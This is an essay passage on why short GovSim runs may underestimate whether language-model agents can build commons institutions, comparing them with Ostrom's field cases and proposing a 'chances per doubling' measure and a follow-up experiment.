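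Ostrom's *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems* (2009) lists conditions under which users are likely to organize. Four of them concern the resource.

It helps if the resource covers a moderate area, because a very large one is expensive to monitor and a very small one may not produce enough to justify the effort. Users can estimate what a rule would do if the resource is predictable. Resources that stay put, such as trees, are easier to manage than ones that move, such as wildlife or river water.

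The fourth condition, productivity, discourages rule-making when it is very high or very low. While a resource seems abundant, rules take time and effort to make and appear to bring no benefit. Once it is exhausted, users would have to put in that work with little prospect of a harvest to share. Ostrom therefore expected people to organize when they could see some scarcity but still had something worth saving.

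Slow growth makes a depleted resource seem less likely to recover. With 6 tons left, GovSim's lake would take 30 months to refill at g = 1.1 instead of five, and a group that needed fish to eat might see no point in agreeing to a fishing ban.

But slow growth also gives users more time to act before they reach that stage. Suppose fishers take a fixed catch 10% above what a full lake can sustain, notice the decline when the stock falls below 80 tons, and give up when it falls below 20. On the doubling lake, they would have two monthly meetings between those points, with the stock at 70 tons and then 30. At g = 1.1, they would have twelve meetings.

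However, a twelve-month run on the slow lake would end when the fishers had only just noticed a problem. Slower growth would in principle give agents more time to make rules, but unless the run were also extended, it would end before they had much reason to make any. If they made none, the researcher couldn't conclude that they were unable to.

GovSim's fishery starts full, which in Ostrom's terms is when users have the least reason to make rules. It is otherwise an easy resource to organize around, because it is small, its growth is predictable and its fish can't leave.

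### Counting meetings instead of years

It would be unfair to compare a decade in Alanya directly with twelve simulated months, because language models can draft a rule in seconds and GovSim's agents can meet after every harvest. The agents also start with information, such as the growth rule and the exact stock, that people spent years collecting. Alanya's fishers had to map their fishing sites, and California's water producers needed an investigation to determine the safe yield.

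Users can also start from an existing design instead of inventing every institution themselves. In the Philippines, tenant farmers could form an irrigation society, or *zanjera*, using an established type of contract that set out each member's vote, land and labor. By 1979, the province of Ilocos Norte had 686 communal irrigation systems. Language models may be able to do the same, since their training text probably includes many descriptions of quotas and fines.

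A fairer measure might be the number of times users can change their rules while the stock doubles. The table gives this number for several of the simulations and for Alanya. The Alanya figure is only an illustration, based on the assumption that the fish could increase by 20% a year and the fishers could revise the rota once a year.

| Setting | Chance to change the rules | Time for the stock to double | Chances per doubling |
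|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | Monthly discussion | 1 month | 1 |
| Voting village, rich lake | Vote each round | 1.5 rounds | 1.5 |
| Voting village, harsh lake | Vote each round | 3.8 rounds | 3.8 |
| GovSim's lake with g = 1.1 | Monthly discussion | 7.3 months | 7.3 |
| Alanya, illustrative | Yearly lottery | 3.8 years | 3.8 |

By this measure, GovSim's agents have less opportunity to build rules than Alanya's fishers had, even though GovSim's twelve months cover more resource doublings than the fishers' decade would. The resource in GovSim can change a great deal between one discussion and the next.

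The number of attempts also matters. In the printed examples from Gupta and colleagues' village, agents took 10 to 30 votes to settle on a fishing effort, while Alanya's fishers may have needed about ten seasons. These are isolated examples of different problems, but they suggest that agents may not need far fewer trials just because they write rules quickly. A group can discuss a quota at any time, but it learns whether the quota works only after people have fished under it and the stock has regrown.

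Enforcement takes several rounds for the same reason. Suppose GovSim's fishers agree on a quota in the first month. Someone breaks it in month two and gets a warning, breaks it again in month three and pays a fine, and obeys it in month four. The others can't judge whether the penalties worked until then. A twelve-month run has time for perhaps three such sequences, provided the violations don't empty the lake first.

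Traditional Japanese villages in Ostrom's book had penalties of this kind for misusing common land. Guards often demanded cash and sake for an occasional offense, while the most serious cases could lead to ostracism or banishment. Violations could also reveal a problem with the rule. In one village, a guard found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the permitted date. They believed the headman had set the date too late to save their vegetables. They still had to donate to the village school, but users who see such a case may learn that they need to change the date as well as punish the offenders.

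In a well-behaved group, a short run may contain nothing to punish. Five fishers make 60 catch decisions in twelve months. If they broke the rules at the low rate recorded for Castellón's irrigators, there would be a 62% chance of no violations. A researcher who saw no penalties in such a run couldn't tell whether the agents were unable to enforce their rules or hadn't needed to.

Twelve rounds are enough to test whether agents can agree on a limit, and some GovSim groups do so in their first conversation. But twelve rounds are too few to test whether agents can build a system of monitoring and graduated penalties, see how it performs and improve it. Agents can draft rules faster than real communities did, which makes up for some of the difference in years, but they still need more harvests to see how well the rules work.

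Counting chances per doubling isn't useful for groundwater or river water, which don't reproduce, or for a group that takes everything before its first meeting. In those cases, researchers could count how many meetings remain before the current rate of use puts the resource beyond recovery. That count would be zero for a group that empties GovSim's lake in the first month.

An experiment could test whether agents need more discussion or more experience. One set of runs would add conversations between harvests, and an improvement there would mean that agents had lacked time to negotiate. Another set would slow the resource's growth and lengthen the run, so that agents had more harvests per doubling. If only this second change helped, agents had needed more chances to see their rules in use.
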